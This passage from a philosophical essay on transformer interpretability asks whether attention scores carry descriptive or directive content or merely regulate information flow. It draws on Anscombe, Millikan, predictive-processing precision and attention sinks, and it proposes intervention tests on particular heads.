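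Language models may have something similar. *Attention Sinks* (2025) describes sinks that form at later tokens, at positions that depend on the text. Tokens that attend to the same sink receive a common component, which works as a tag, and they stay grouped in deeper layers. If later layers use the tags, a token's attention weights determine which group the model puts it in, which is a kind of control but also a way to record a classification.

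### Commands have content too

People who read the score as a control signal usually infer that it has no content because it controls what happens. This does not follow in general, since commands control what people do and also have content.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may contain the same words. If both say butter but the man bought margarine, he made a mistake in what he bought, and the detective made one in what he wrote. The detective's list has descriptive content, which is true or false, while the shopping list has directive content, which someone carries out or fails to carry out.

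Millikan holds that the simplest representations describe and direct at once, as the hen's call to her chicks does. A parent who says "we don't eat peas with our fingers" likewise describes a custom and tells a child to follow it. Such a signal has a descriptive content, which is the condition its consumer needs in order to succeed, and a directive content, which is what the consumer has the function of bringing about when the signal guides it.

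None of this work is about attention, but we can apply it to the score of 2 for "Maria". If the score is a directive, the obvious candidate is "fetch from there", and its success conditions depend on what counts as fetching.

| Possible content of the high score | When it would fail |
|---|---|
| Give "Maria" the most weight | Never, if the head computes correctly |
| Bring "She" the information that the next prediction needs | The value vector at "Maria" lacks that information |
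| "She" means Maria | The pronoun refers to someone else |

The first content, "fetch from there", is too easy to attribute. A string that raises a puppet's arm doesn't command the arm, because a command can be given without being carried out, whereas pulling the string simply raises the arm. Attention scores likewise fix the output of the softmax, which sets the weights in the weighted sum. If "fetch from there" meant only this, calling a score a directive would add nothing to calling it a valve.

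The second content, "fetch from there", can fail in an ordinary way, as when the head gives most of its weight to "Maria" but retrieves a vector with no information about whether the name is singular. Because it can fail, it is a real directive, provided that training shaped the value matrix and the later layers to use what is retrieved. But it is so general that it would suit nearly any head, and a failure to carry it out is hard to distinguish from a retrieval that is merely unhelpful.

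The third content is descriptive, and together with the second it would make the score one of Millikan's double signals, which both describe and direct. Its content would be "the referent is there, so fetch from there." The description can be false even when following the instruction is useful, as when a head wrongly picks "Clara" but that token's value vector still helps the prediction. If the score were only a control signal, like the setting of a valve, it could be wrong only by directing the flow of information badly.

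For a sink, the directive is "add nothing", and it succeeds when the value vector is short enough. The score may also be descriptive. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to an apostrophe when the previous token is one, and otherwise attends to the marker at the start of the sequence. High weight on the marker therefore goes with the previous token not being an apostrophe.

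### Trusting the eyes or the ears

Neuroscience has a similar dispute. According to predictive theories, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects itself when the input differs. It multiplies each correction by a precision, which is high for reliable signals and low for noisy ones, so reliable signals have more influence. Karl Friston, the neuroscientist who did most to develop these theories, identifies attention with this weighting.

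Suppose your eyes place a sound 10 degrees to your right and your ears place it 16 degrees to your right. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two estimates, the best way to combine them, under standard assumptions about noise, is

$$\hat{x} = \frac{\pi_1 x_1 + \pi_2 x_2}{\pi_1 + \pi_2}, \qquad \pi = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the typical size of a source's errors. If that is 1 degree for the eyes and 2 for the ears, the precisions are 1 and 0.25, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the best estimate is 11.2 degrees. A head could do exactly this calculation. If its scores were the natural logarithms of the precisions, 0 and −1.39, softmax would turn them into weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

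Philosophers sympathetic to these theories, such as Jakob Hohwy and Andy Clark, describe the brain as estimating how far to trust its signals. On that view, a precision has content about the signals themselves. A sceptic can say that the brain just turns some signals up and others down. Orlandi has argued similarly that the background assumptions in models of vision are biases in how the visual system works, not things it represents. One could extend this argument to precision.

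The sceptic is right that turning a signal up doesn't require a representation of its reliability. But precision, unlike the setting of a fuel valve, has a standard of correctness separate from whether the setting helped this time. How much your ears err is a fact about many occasions. If the sound comes from 16 degrees, trusting your eyes was unhelpful, but the weights of 0.8 and 0.2 still matched the reliability of the two senses. If the brain had weighted both senses equally, its estimate of 13 degrees would have been closer to the sound, but it would have got their reliability wrong.

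For attention heads, this suggests looking for a fact that determines what the weight should be, whether or not the weight helps. The presence of an apostrophe and the reference of a pronoun are such facts, but relevance to the next prediction isn't, because it just means usefulness. The analogy is also limited because a weight in a transformer isn't generally a measure of trust. Maria's value vector, for example, could be perfectly reliable and still have nothing to do with "She".

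### Multiplying in either order

The control reading assumes that the weight operates on the value vector, so that the vector is the data and the weight is the control. In the arithmetic, though, 0.67 times a vector is the same as the vector times 0.67. The head's whole output can also be written with the values doing the operating:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.67\\0.24\\0.09\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.76\\0.33\end{pmatrix}$$

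The columns of the matrix are the value vectors of "Maria", "sang" and the full stop. Here the weights are the input, and the values determine how the head converts them into an output. The output is linear in either the weights or the values when the other is held fixed, so either can be treated as the multiplier. If being a multiplier meant having no content, the value vectors would have no content either.

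In AM radio, for comparison, the transmitter multiplies a steady wave by a voltage that follows the announcer's voice. An engineer could describe the voice as a control on the wave's strength, but the changes in strength carry everything the announcer says.

Some heads seem to work like this. The apostrophe head is in the first layer of Gemma 7B, where the residual stream at each position contains only the token itself, so the value vector at an apostrophe must be the same in every text. The value vector at the opening marker is also constant, and it is short. The head's output is therefore roughly a fixed vector multiplied by the weight when the head is on, and close to zero when it is off. Only the weight varies with the text. Fesser and colleagues found something similar in broadcasting sinks. Replacing a sink's value vector with the one from another image had much less effect than inserting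 an ordinary value vector, which suggests that the broadcast is largely the same for every image. Any information such a head carries about the image would then be in its weights, and if those are constant too, the head adds the same vector for every image.

The weight and the value vector still differ in format. A weight is a single magnitude that scales every entry of the value vector equally. The value vector can point in thousands of possible directions, and every receiving position uses the same vector. With a single source, the value vector alone determines the output's direction. But a single magnitude can also represent something, as a fuel gauge's needle does.

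A follower of Ramsey can answer that the product of weight and value represents something, and that the weight merely helps to cause that product. This seems a fair description of the apostrophe head, whose output could stand for "the previous token was an apostrophe". But this answer treats the weight and the value alike, which means abandoning the claim that the content lies in what the head passes on and not in how much.

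### Separating the readings for one head

The algebra for sinks suggests a way to test a particular head. It splits the head's behaviour into the total weight $g$ that doesn't go to the sink, the other tokens' shares $r$ of that weight, and the values. An experimenter can change each of these while holding the other two fixed, and see how the model responds.

| Change | If the score represents a condition | If it points | If it only regulates a flow |
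|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the values with their average over many texts | The model still responds to whether the head attended | The model loses the item it needed | The head's contribution loses its use |
| Move the shares to other tokens | Little change | The model uses a different item | Little change |
| Raise or lower $g$ | The model changes its verdict | Little change until $g$ is very low | The head's influence grows or shrinks |

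Many heads will give mixed results. A head can represent a relation just by choosing which of two names to fetch, and this test would classify it as a pointer. To identify such heads, the experimenter would also need texts in which the relation changes while the attention stays fixed.

Earlier experiments suggest that the gaze heads in Qwen3-VL would behave like pointers, because changing their values changed which letter the model read, and changing their queries changed which panel it read. They also suggest that the concordance heads would fall in the first column, because the features those heads fetched from "banana" didn't explain the model's answers.

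Passing the first row isn't enough for representation, because a state can have effects without being able to mislead. The apostrophe head would pass it trivially, since its value at an apostrophe never varies. To test whether this head's weight can mislead, an experimenter could take a text with a lone letter "t" and an apostrophe many words earlier, then force the head to attend from the "t" to the apostrophe. The value vector would be the one the head normally fetches, and only the weight would be wrong. If the model then treated the "t" as the end of a word like "don't", the weight would have misled it about what came just before.
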